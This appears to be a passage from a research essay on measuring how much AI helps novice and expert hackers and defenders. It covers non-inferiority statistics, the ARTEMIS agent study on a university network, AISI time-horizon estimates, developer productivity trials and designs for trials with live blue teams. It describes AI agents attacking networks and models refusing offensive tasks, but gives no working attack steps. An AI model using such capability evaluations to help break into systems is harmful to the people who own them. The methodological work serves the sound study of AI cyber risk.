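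The novices without AI show whether the target requires expertise. If they do as well as the professionals, then the fact that novices with AI also match the professionals is not evidence that AI helped.

### Testing for parity

Suppose 45 of 100 novices with AI succeed, and 50 of 100 unassisted professionals do. The difference is −5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 7.1 points

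The 95% confidence interval for the difference between novices and professionals runs from about −19 to +9 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.48). That doesn't show parity, because the novices could still be about 19 points worse. In small trials, even a large difference may not be significant. For example, if 3 of 10 novices and 6 of 10 professionals succeed, the novices' success rate is half that of the professionals, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.37).

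A non-inferiority test requires evidence of parity. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would still accept as parity. They conclude that novices are non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the example fails the test because its interval extends down to −19, which is below −10. The interval doesn't show that the novices are worse either, so the result is inconclusive.

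An equivalence test must also rule out that the novices are better by more than the margin. It usually uses a 90% confidence interval, which must lie entirely between −10 and +10. Here the interval is about −17 to +7, so it does not show equivalence. A non-inferiority test suits this question better because novices who outperform professionals are at least as worrying as novices who match them.

The margin should be much smaller than the professionals' lead over unassisted novices. If that lead were 12 points, a 10-point margin could count novices whom AI had barely helped as equal to professionals. If 5 of 100 unassisted novices succeed in the example, the professionals' lead is 45 points. AI closes 40 of those points, or 89% of the gap, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 118%. The trial would be good evidence that AI closed more than half of the gap, even though it doesn't show parity.

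Showing parity takes many people. For an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test,

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (margin + p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of novices with AI and of professionals. If both are 50%, each group needs about 390 people. If the novices' true rate is 45%, each needs about 1,560. With only 100 per group, the novices would have to beat the professionals by about 4 points to pass. Even the Tularosa experiment on decoys had only 132 professionals.

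### How a professional baseline goes wrong

Careless work usually makes a real difference harder to find, which is a problem for researchers in an ordinary trial but can produce the result they are looking for in a parity test. Suppose 20 of the 100 professionals lose interest and leave early, and ten of them would otherwise have succeeded. The professionals' success rate falls from 50% to 40%, which puts the novices 5 points ahead, with an interval from about −9 to +19. The trial passes the non-inferiority test only because those professionals left early.

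| Fault | Effect on how novices compare | What to report about each professional |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative recruits | Better or worse | How they were recruited, current job, years of paid attack work, certificates, published vulnerabilities |
| Low pay or effort | Better | Pay, whether it depended on results, hours actually worked |
| Unfamiliar tools | Better | Usual tools, and which of them were available |
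| Wrong specialism | Better | Main specialism, and experience with this kind of target |
| Too little time | Usually better | Time allowed, and the usual length of a similar job |
| Contest winners' times used as typical | Worse | Time taken or time of giving up, including for those who failed |

Researchers should also report each person's result and any earlier contact with the target. They should report any use of AI during the test too, because a professional who used a chatbot can't serve as an unassisted baseline.

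The mix of professionals a study recruits can change whether novices appear better or worse than professionals. Suppose senior testers succeed 60% of the time and junior ones 30%. A sample that is 80% senior would succeed 54% of the time, so novices who succeed 45% of the time would look worse. But if only 40% of working testers are senior, the profession's average is 42%, slightly below the novices' rate. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if they recorded each tester's seniority and know what share of the profession is senior.

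Contest records often give only the time of the first solve, which is much shorter than a typical solve time. Suppose 100 teams solve a challenge in a median of two hours, and about two-thirds of them take between 54 minutes and four and a half hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest team will typically finish in about 17 minutes. A novice who needs an hour with AI would be much slower than that team but faster than most of the others.

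### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues avoided some of these faults when they compared AI agents with ten professionals on the computer science network of a large American research university. The network was in daily use and had about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents attacked it from identical Kali Linux machines, with a student's access rights.

The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours of work and paid a flat $2,000. For ten hours, that is about $200 an hour, compared with an average American tester's salary of about $60 an hour. However, a flat fee gives people no financial reason to keep looking once they have found something.

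They also published each professional's credentials and self-ratings in five areas. The group varied in its specialisms, with self-rated skill at attacking websites ranging from 4 to 9 out of 10. The three best performers all rated their overall hacking skill at 8, but so did the person who came seventh.

The main agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. Its supervising model gives tasks to sub-agents that can work in parallel, and a separate component tries to reproduce their findings before submitting them. The researchers ran two versions once each, one on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models, and scored the first ten hours of each run.

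| | Total score | Valid findings | Model fees per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 | |
| Median professional | 59.0 | | |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 | |

Besides the severity points, a participant who exploited a flaw got points for the difficulty of finding it and points for the difficulty of exploiting it. One who only confirmed that the flaw existed got the finding points minus a fifth of the exploitation points.

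The stronger version beat nine of the ten professionals. If the ten were a random sample, the share of their profession it could beat would be between about 56% and nearly 100%. But they were volunteers recruited through referrals and professional communities, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for a reliable statistical test. The GPT-5 version beat five professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. Only the GPT-5 version was much cheaper than a professional. The stronger version, which came second overall, cost about as much per hour as a salaried tester.

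Several features of the study make it hard to compare the agents with professionals in normal work. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, while these professionals had up to ten active hours over four days. The winner had started exploring the network from outside before receiving a test machine. University staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The published instructions didn't ban AI assistants, so the professionals may not have been an unassisted baseline. Lin and colleagues also say they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the best professionals had attacked this network. If they used that design in the scored runs, the agent benefited indirectly from that professional's work.

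The agents and professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. On an older server, the professionals gave up when their browsers wouldn't load the page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A novice can look at a web page and describe it to an agent, so a novice with ARTEMIS might have done better than ARTEMIS alone, but the study didn't test this.

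The choice of agent program also had a large effect. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a research agent called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task. A novice using an ordinary coding agent in 2025 might therefore have had much less help than the ARTEMIS scores suggest. These models are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today.

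### Model ability in expert hours

AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, regardless of how long a model takes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's own tasks.

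To estimate a horizon, researchers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve such as

log odds of success = a − b × log(expert time)

The horizon is the expert time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the latest figures, from around the start of July. The leading models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. These figures predate the Astra models' success on the Zero Energy range.

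The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's set in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours at a 50% chance of success with two million tokens. AISI's figures are for an 80% chance of success, so the two aren't comparable.

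Errors in the human times directly affect the horizon. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. If only the long tasks have inflated times, progress looks too fast. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from one hour to eight in a year, but the eight-hour tasks really take four. The horizon has then doubled twice instead of three times, so the doubling time is six months, not four. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them.

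Measuring task length by contest winners' times makes AI time horizons too short. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a research note by Sean Peters, relied mainly on first-solve times from contests. In a discussion of the note, Peters agreed that relying on these times could help explain why its horizons were much shorter than METR's for software engineering. In a follow-up post, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he planned to pay a security expert to estimate task times and to check those estimates against the contest records.

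AISI also groups tasks by the experience they typically require. A set of 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience and eight for experts with at least ten years in the field. A model that solves an expert-level task has not necessarily matched an expert, whose job also includes working out which tasks are worth attempting.

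### What novices with AI have achieved

Neither the ARTEMIS study nor the time horizons measure what novices can do with AI, because in both cases the agents worked alone. Researchers could try to combine such results with a study of novices:

novices with agent − professionals = (novices with agent − agent alone) + (agent alone − professionals)

Adding the two differences works only if both studies use the same agent and targets. The total is also less certain than either difference. If each difference has a margin of error of 14 points and the studies are independent, the total has a margin of about 20 points. The novices' effect could also be negative, as in the invented trial of people directing agents.

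No published hacking trial appears to have tested whether novices with AI are non-inferior to unassisted professionals. Meta's study came closest, since novices and experts attempted the same kinds of challenges, but the novices used the model only after an hour's practice, and none completed all four phases. The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues was designed to study attackers below expert level, so its technical participants can't serve as a professional baseline. The mostly experienced testers who worked without AI in *Beyond Automation* could serve as one, but the study had almost no novices to compare with them.

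Other evidence shows that some novices can complete harder hacking tasks with AI, but it doesn't compare them with professionals. Tang and colleagues saw contest players with little or no hacking knowledge use AI to learn missing concepts and solve challenges they could not otherwise have approached. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit had no formal security training, but nobody reported how long a professional would have needed for the same task.

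More direct evidence comes from biology, where Zhang and colleagues compared novices with experts on several benchmarks. With AI, the novices often approached or exceeded the experts' accuracy. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. But the benchmarks used written questions, and the wet-lab trial found no comparable gain in laboratory work. Matching experts' answers is therefore weak evidence that novices can match experts' practical work, in biology or in hacking.

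## What software developer trials suggest about expert hackers

AI may also help experts, but few trials measure by how much, because professional hackers are scarce and expensive. Software developers are easier to recruit, and their work overlaps with hacking. Like hackers, they read other people's code, work out why programs behave unexpectedly and use many of the same tools. Trials with developers can't establish how much AI helps expert hackers, but they show how badly experts can misjudge AI's effect and how to measure it with few participants.

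### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025), the best-known of these trials, found that AI slowed experts down. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

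Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At these rates, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developer believed it would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8).

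The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long a task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, probably because people don't do the same task both with and without it, so they can't compare.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five of 21 possible causes, including the developers' familiarity with their projects, contributed to the slowdown, but the trial was too small to test each cause reliably.

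The slowdown describes the tools of February to June 2025, and METR no longer considers it a good guide to current ones.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

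The true time savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that would benefit most, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

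This problem may also have affected the first trial. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 20% speed-up after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with 6% in the data as a whole. The difference is only a rough guide to the possible bias, because the reanalysis deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speed-up.

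Agents also made it hard for some developers to say how long a task had taken, because these developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but respondents can again misjudge how much it speeds them up. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents may well be faster than developers were in 2025, but the survey can't show by how much.

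### Trials on unfamiliar code

Developers have generally gained more from AI in experiments where the code was new to them. In Borg (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professionals, the median time to add a feature to a web application was 30.7% lower with AI. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, gave 69 people, 14 of them professionals, two small programming tasks with up to 75 minutes for each. With AI, the median share of a task completed more than doubled, but participants answered fewer questions about their own code correctly.

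Newer tools can add to these gains. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers get to know an existing codebase. An agent cut the average task time by 61.7% compared with a chat assistant, though the code was not significantly more correct. All the developers used AI, so the experiment doesn't measure the total gain over working without it.

AI doesn't necessarily speed up work on unfamiliar code, however. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers used a programming library that was new to all of them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

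A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), addresses several of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company in India to no AI, weaker models or stronger models. The company removed everyone's access to AI tools without warning, so employees could not decline to take part to avoid losing it. The researchers chose the tasks, and the code had never been online. They also ran the models alone on every task.

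All the employees who couldn't code received AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to give them programming tasks without it. The researchers assumed that these employees would have scored zero without AI. That may be nearly true for programming, but a hacking trial shouldn't rely on the same assumption, because some novices break into easy targets unaided.

### An experiment in reverse engineering

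The closest security evidence comes from reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for this work. About 68% found the models occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was to summarise what a function (a small, self-contained part of a program) does.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts, recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts. Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. The experts reported an average of six years' experience and the novices two, so the novices were not beginners.

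Each person analysed two programs of about 450 lines, one with AI and one without, in random order. One program imitated a server that accepts commands over a network, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Participants could read the code but not run it, and they had to explain how someone could obtain a flag without carrying out the attack themselves. The AI models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could summarise functions, suggest names for them, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions.

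Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. The "understanding rate" is this score divided by the minutes spent. With AI, novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts' rate barely changed.

Basque and colleagues conclude that novices with AI reached expert level, because the novices' rate did not differ significantly from the experts'. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the rates were equal. Basque and colleagues also don't report a test of whether novices gained more from AI than experts did.

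The rate can mislead because it favors people who stop early. Someone who scores 3 points in 30 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who solves the whole challenge in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI helped novices understand code quickly than that it helped them finish the analysis.

With AI, experts spent less time on four functions that used standard algorithms and more time on two that used custom ones, so they may have spent the time they saved on harder parts of the program. Three participants reported a vulnerability that didn't exist after the AI suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function concerned. Participants who used the vulnerability finder more tended to score lower, but they may have turned to it because they were stuck.

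EURECOM, a research institute that took part in the experiment, compares its experts with METR's developers and argues that checking and correcting AI output cancelled out the time saved for both groups. The evidence for this is weaker in reverse engineering, where 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding and half of those came from people working without AI.

Meta's experts, who used a chatbot, also showed no measurable gain. But the experienced testers in *Beyond Automation* gained a lot from using an agent in 2026. This suggests that experts may have gained little in earlier studies because the tools were older, rather than because they were experts.

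### From developers to hackers

The clearest reason to expect hackers to gain more than METR's developers did is that attackers usually face systems they have never seen. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who was using an unfamiliar feature estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Unfamiliarity may not raise the expected gain much for experts, who know the common types of network and flaw even when the target is new. Basque's experts gained little even though they had never seen the programs before.

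Attackers should also gain more from AI than developers do, because their code doesn't have to meet the same quality standards. METR's developers had to produce code that other people would accept and maintain, and 75% of them said they read every line the AI wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar obstacle in data from 718 companies, where agents made coding more productive but code review took longer. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes to write and 30 to review. If AI halves the writing time and doubles the review time, the developer still needs 90 minutes, while an attacker who needs no review saves 30.

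An exploit may need to work only once, and the attacker often finds out immediately whether it worked. But if a failed exploit crashes the target, the attacker may not get a second chance, so careful attackers will still spend time checking an exploit before they use it.

Developers rarely ask for anything that a model would refuse, so the estimate of uplift should be lower for hackers than for developers, at least when the hackers use models with safeguards.

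Detection lowers the estimate too, because a failed attempt only wastes a developer's time but can get an attacker caught. Suppose an agent's exploit works 30% of the time and the agent can try ten times. It will succeed 97% of the time if failures have no consequences. If each failure carries a 20% risk that defenders remove the attacker, the success rate falls to 68%.

Developer trials also measure time saved, which researchers can compare because developers complete most of their tasks, whereas many hacking attempts fail. Saving 20% of the time turns failure into success only for people who were close to finishing. Working faster won't help an attacker who lacks an essential idea, but a model that supplies the idea could make a much larger difference than researchers would predict from any developer trial.

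The first two differences suggest larger gains for hackers than for developers, and the next two suggest smaller ones. Nobody has measured how much each difference matters, so researchers can't adjust METR's 19% slowdown, or any newer speed-up, to estimate the effect on hacking.

### Designing a trial for expert hackers

The methods of these trials apply to expert hackers better than their results do. METR's experience shows that researchers should measure how long experts take instead of asking them how much time AI saved. METR's developers reported their own time on each task, but METR could check many of those reports against screen recordings. A hacking trial can take the times directly from its logs.

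When experts are scarce, randomly assigning tasks instead of people to the AI and no-AI conditions gives a much more precise estimate. Suppose 16 experts each complete 15 tasks, half of the variation in log completion times comes from differences between people, and AI helps everyone equally. Assigning each person to a single condition would then give a confidence interval about four times as wide as randomly assigning each person's tasks. Assigning by task works best when tasks are short, such as analysing a program or writing an exploit for a known flaw. Researchers should choose the tasks themselves, so that experts can't hold back the ones that would benefit most from AI.

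Experts may still refuse to take part even if researchers choose the tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These would suit professional hackers, few of whom would agree to work without AI for months. Researchers should also report how many people declined and why.

Researchers should also record each participant's experience with the tool. Only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before the trial. In the experiment that Borg reports, habitual AI users had a mean speed-up of 55.9%, but Basque and colleagues found no link between experience with AI and understanding rate. Habitual users may differ from other people in many ways, so testing whether practice helps would require randomly assigning some participants to extra training.

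Finally, researchers should repeat the trial as models improve. If a new trial's results differ from an old one's, the cause could be the better model or changes in participants and tasks. Including an older model as a third arm in the new trial, much as Bennett and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models, would separate these effects.

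## Adding live defenders, with and without AI

Nobody was watching most of the targets described so far, so a failed exploit couldn't get an attacker caught, and a careless attacker could do as well as a careful one. A blue team can notice an intruder, slow them down by changing passwords, evict them from the network or mislead them with decoys. Most trials don't penalize an agent for guessing thousands of passwords in a few minutes, but on a company's network this could give the attacker away. AI could also help people break in without helping them stay unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests evasion separately from network attacks.

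Sperisen and colleagues, who called for tests with active defenders after RAND's retest, warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The target is effectively undefended if the blue team misses every attacker, and the trial has a floor effect if the team stops them all.

### Alerts, scripts and people

Researchers can add some defence without hiring a blue team.

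| Defence | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alerts | Show when someone could have noticed the attack, but nothing responds | Low | Same rules for every attacker |
| Scripted responses | Block attackers who break a fixed rule, such as too many wrong passwords | Low once built | Same rules for every attacker, who may learn to avoid them |
| AI defender | Investigates and adapts, but may make mistakes a person wouldn't | Model fees | Same model and instructions, but different actions each time |
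| Live blue team | Closest to a well-staffed company, including fatigue and misjudgement | Several people's pay for every attack | Teams differ and learn |

Researchers can also save the records of an attack, including the alerts, and later ask many analysts to find the intruder in them. This allows a precise comparison of analysts with and without AI, but the analysts can't stop the attack and the attacker can't react to them.

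### Running a defended trial

Suppose a trial has 48 attackers, half of them with AI, and 12 blue teams of three people. Each attacker gets a fresh copy of the same network for eight hours. Each team faces one attacker a day for four days, two from each arm in random order. Both arms therefore face the same 12 teams, and whatever a team learns about the network during the week affects both arms about equally.

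Every team should have the same roles, monitoring tools, working hours and preparation time. The rules must require teams to keep the imitation company's email, website and other services running, because otherwise the easiest defence is to disconnect everything. They should also specify whether an evicted attacker may try again, as a real attacker could.

A team that expects an attack every morning will be more alert than ordinary security staff. Researchers can make the work more realistic by simulating normal users, starting attacks at random times and including some days without an attack. Even without attack-free days, the trial needs 48 attacker days and 144 defender days. At $1,000 a day, these cost $192,000, four times the cost of the attackers alone.

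Researchers shouldn't tell defenders which arm an attacker is in, or let the schedule reveal it. Defenders may still work it out from the attacker's behaviour. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) describes a Russian exercise in which defence teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents and had to tell them apart. One team won a prize for identifying the source most accurately, though Antipov gives no success rates.

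After each day of a trial, researchers can ask the defending team to guess which arm the attacker was in. If teams guess correctly on 36 of the 48 days, something revealed the arm. This is a flaw if the clue came from the staff or the schedule. If it came from the attack itself, defenders outside the trial could notice it too, so hiding it would make the trial less realistic.

The analysis has to account for four attackers facing each team, for example with a term for the team's strength:

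log odds of a break-in = a + b × AI + team effect

Each team faces equal numbers of attackers from both arms. If differences between teams account for 20% of the variation in attackers' results, the 48 attackers provide as much information as 60 who each faced a different team (48 ÷ (1 − 0.2)), as long as AI helps about equally against every team. With the same variation, if each team faced only one arm, the 48 would provide as much information as 30 (48 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2)).

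Putting several attackers on one network at once would be cheaper, but they would affect each other's results. A noisy attacker with AI might keep the blue team so busy that it misses a quiet one without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

### What to record

A defended trial needs more than a success rate.

| Endpoint | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected success | The attacker reaches the objective before the team reports the intrusion | Attackers who succeed despite being noticed |
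| Time to detection | From the attacker's first action to the team's first correct report | Whether the team then does anything useful |
| Time to eviction | From the attacker's first action to the loss of all their access | Harm done before then |
| Damage before eviction | For example, records copied or hours of service lost | Harms that the researchers didn't think to count |

An alert that nobody reads should not count as a detection. Researchers also need to count false reports, because a team that calls every login suspicious will appear to detect every attacker early. Some attackers will finish before anyone notices them, so researchers need to analyze time to detection and time to attack completion with the competing-event method described earlier.

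A team can do better on one of these endpoints and worse on another. Suppose an attacker without AI copies 1,000 records an hour and the team evicts them after two hours, while an attacker with AI copies 5,000 an hour and is evicted after one. The team evicts the second attacker twice as fast but loses 5,000 records instead of 2,000. The Russian exercise scored teams partly on harm to an imaginary business, and the winning team preserved the most profit.

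Services that the defenders themselves shut down should count as damage too. Studies of AI defenders show how much this matters.

### Giving AI to attackers, defenders or both

If only the attackers in a trial can use AI, the result applies to a world where defenders don't use it. A paired design assigns AI to each side separately, which gives four combinations. The break-in rates in this example are invented.

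| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 30% | 15% |
| Attackers with AI | 55% | 35% |

AI raises attackers' break-in rate by 25 percentage points against unaided defenders (55 − 30) and by 20 points against aided ones (35 − 15). Giving defenders AI lowers the rate by 15 points against unaided attackers (30 − 15) and by 20 points against aided ones (55 − 35). When both sides have AI, the rate is 5 points higher than when neither does (35 − 30).

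A trial that ran only the conditions in the left-hand column, where defenders have no AI, would measure an uplift of 25 points. That is the right figure for a company whose defenders have no AI, but if both sides adopt it, attackers' success rises by only 5 points. Whether the defenders' AI makes the attackers' AI less useful depends on the scale. When defenders have AI, the uplift falls from 25 to 20 percentage points, but the factor by which AI multiplies attackers' success rises from 1.8 to 2.3.

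The 5-point change is much harder to measure than the 25-point uplift. A trial needs about 57 attackers in each of two combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 55%. To detect a rise from 30% to 35%, it needs about 1,370 in each, even if every attacker faces a different team. With 100 attackers in each, the 95% confidence interval around the 5-point change would run from about −8 to 18, so the trial couldn't show which side gained more.

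The number of blue teams is the other constraint. If six of the 12 teams in the earlier trial had AI for the whole week, the estimate of its value to defenders would come from comparing six teams with six others. Each team could instead spend one day in each combination, in random order. This would remove differences between teams from the comparison, but each combination would have only 12 attackers, and a team might keep using what it learned from the AI on days without it.

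### Why one scenario isn't the whole balance

Even if the table's figures were precise, they would describe only one kind of network, one set of tools and one length of attack, so they wouldn't show whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general.

The number of attacks can matter more than the success rate. If AI lets attackers make 4,000 attempts instead of 1,000, and their success rate rises from 30% to 35%, they break in 1,400 times instead of 300. Cost also matters, because defenders have to pay to protect a network all year, while attackers pay only for their attempts.

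A trial also starts with a fixed set of weaknesses, whereas AI can help a real company remove some of them before anyone attacks. AISI, for example, fixed several real problems after searching its own cloud systems with AI's help. A trial that begins with the intrusion would measure neither this benefit nor the harm if attackers used AI to exploit newly published flaws before companies could install the patches.

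Not everyone will have the same access to AI, either. If every attacker but only a fifth of defenders had AI, the break-in rate in the example would be 51% (0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 55), close to the 55% for defenders without AI. Developers' rules on access could favour either side. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals when OpenAI introduced a more permissive model for those it had vetted. Such a model helps defenders who qualify, but not a small company with no security staff to apply.

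### Trials of AI for defenders

The main randomised trials of AI for defenders come from Microsoft, which sells the tools tested. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI assistant on 149 security novices and 147 professionals. Participants investigated two prepared incidents, a ransomware attack and an email fraud. They answered multiple-choice questions, marked out of 15, and wrote a summary.

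| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 26% |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 23% |

Novices with AI scored higher than professionals without it, but this doesn't show that novices with AI could replace professionals on a blue team. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the questions closely matched what the assistant could do, and the professionals had none of their usual tools. The researchers also excluded people who scored worse than random guessing. If AI lifted some weak participants above that threshold, the exclusion removed more weak people from the control arm than from the AI arm and made AI look less useful than it was.

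The written summaries are weaker evidence because participants could paste in the assistant's own summary, and the AI model that graded the summaries counted key facts without checking for false claims.

Professionals took 26% longer with AI to choose a response, the task closest to evicting an attacker. This may be because the task was the shortest and the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open. Like METR's developers, the novices misjudged how much time AI saved them. They estimated 38 minutes, but the control arm took only five minutes longer, partly because many people in it gave up.

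In a later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), administrators were also more accurate with the assistant in every scenario.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 analysts a queue of 25 emails that staff had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious placed first. A third saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that AI was involved.

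Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it judges harmless. If 20% of emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of them, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, the ratio falls to 3.1. In both cases, the third arm's results suggest that about 83% of the gain came from skipping emails and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

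Bono also planted errors in the agent's verdicts. When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of those without AI. An attacker who can fool the agent would therefore often fool the analyst too. A live trial could measure how often attackers would learn to do this, which a fixed set of emails can't.

CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, studied AI use at work instead of in a test. Over ten months, 45 analysts at a security company asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven per person per month. They asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of their requests. The study had no control arm, so it shows what analysts wanted from the model but not whether it helped them catch more attackers.

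None of these studies had a live attacker. Anthropic came closer in 2025 by entering Claude in two American student competitions where teams defend weak networks against a human red team. Claude placed 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifier and sixth of nine in a two-day regional contest.

Both placings may overstate Claude's ability. In the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams, and in the regional contest Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Claude also lost track of its task when one server played an aquarium animation at every login, which filled the model's context window. The contests compared a model with students, so they don't measure how much AI would help a human blue team. The models also date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones.

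### AI on both sides

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI to both human attackers and human defenders. In the closest studies, AI agents attack other AI agents. These studies come largely from Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI for security work.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), two teams of AI agents each defended a machine while attacking the other team's identical one. Across 23 matches of 15 minutes, teams fixed at least one flaw 54% of the time and broke into the opponent's machine 28% of the time. But only 24% fixed a flaw and kept every service running, and 15% did both and kept the opponent out. The researchers found no significant difference between these stricter rates and the break-in rate, and they treat this as evidence that attackers don't have an advantage. The evidence is weak because a non-significant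 difference doesn't show equality and the rates measure different achievements.

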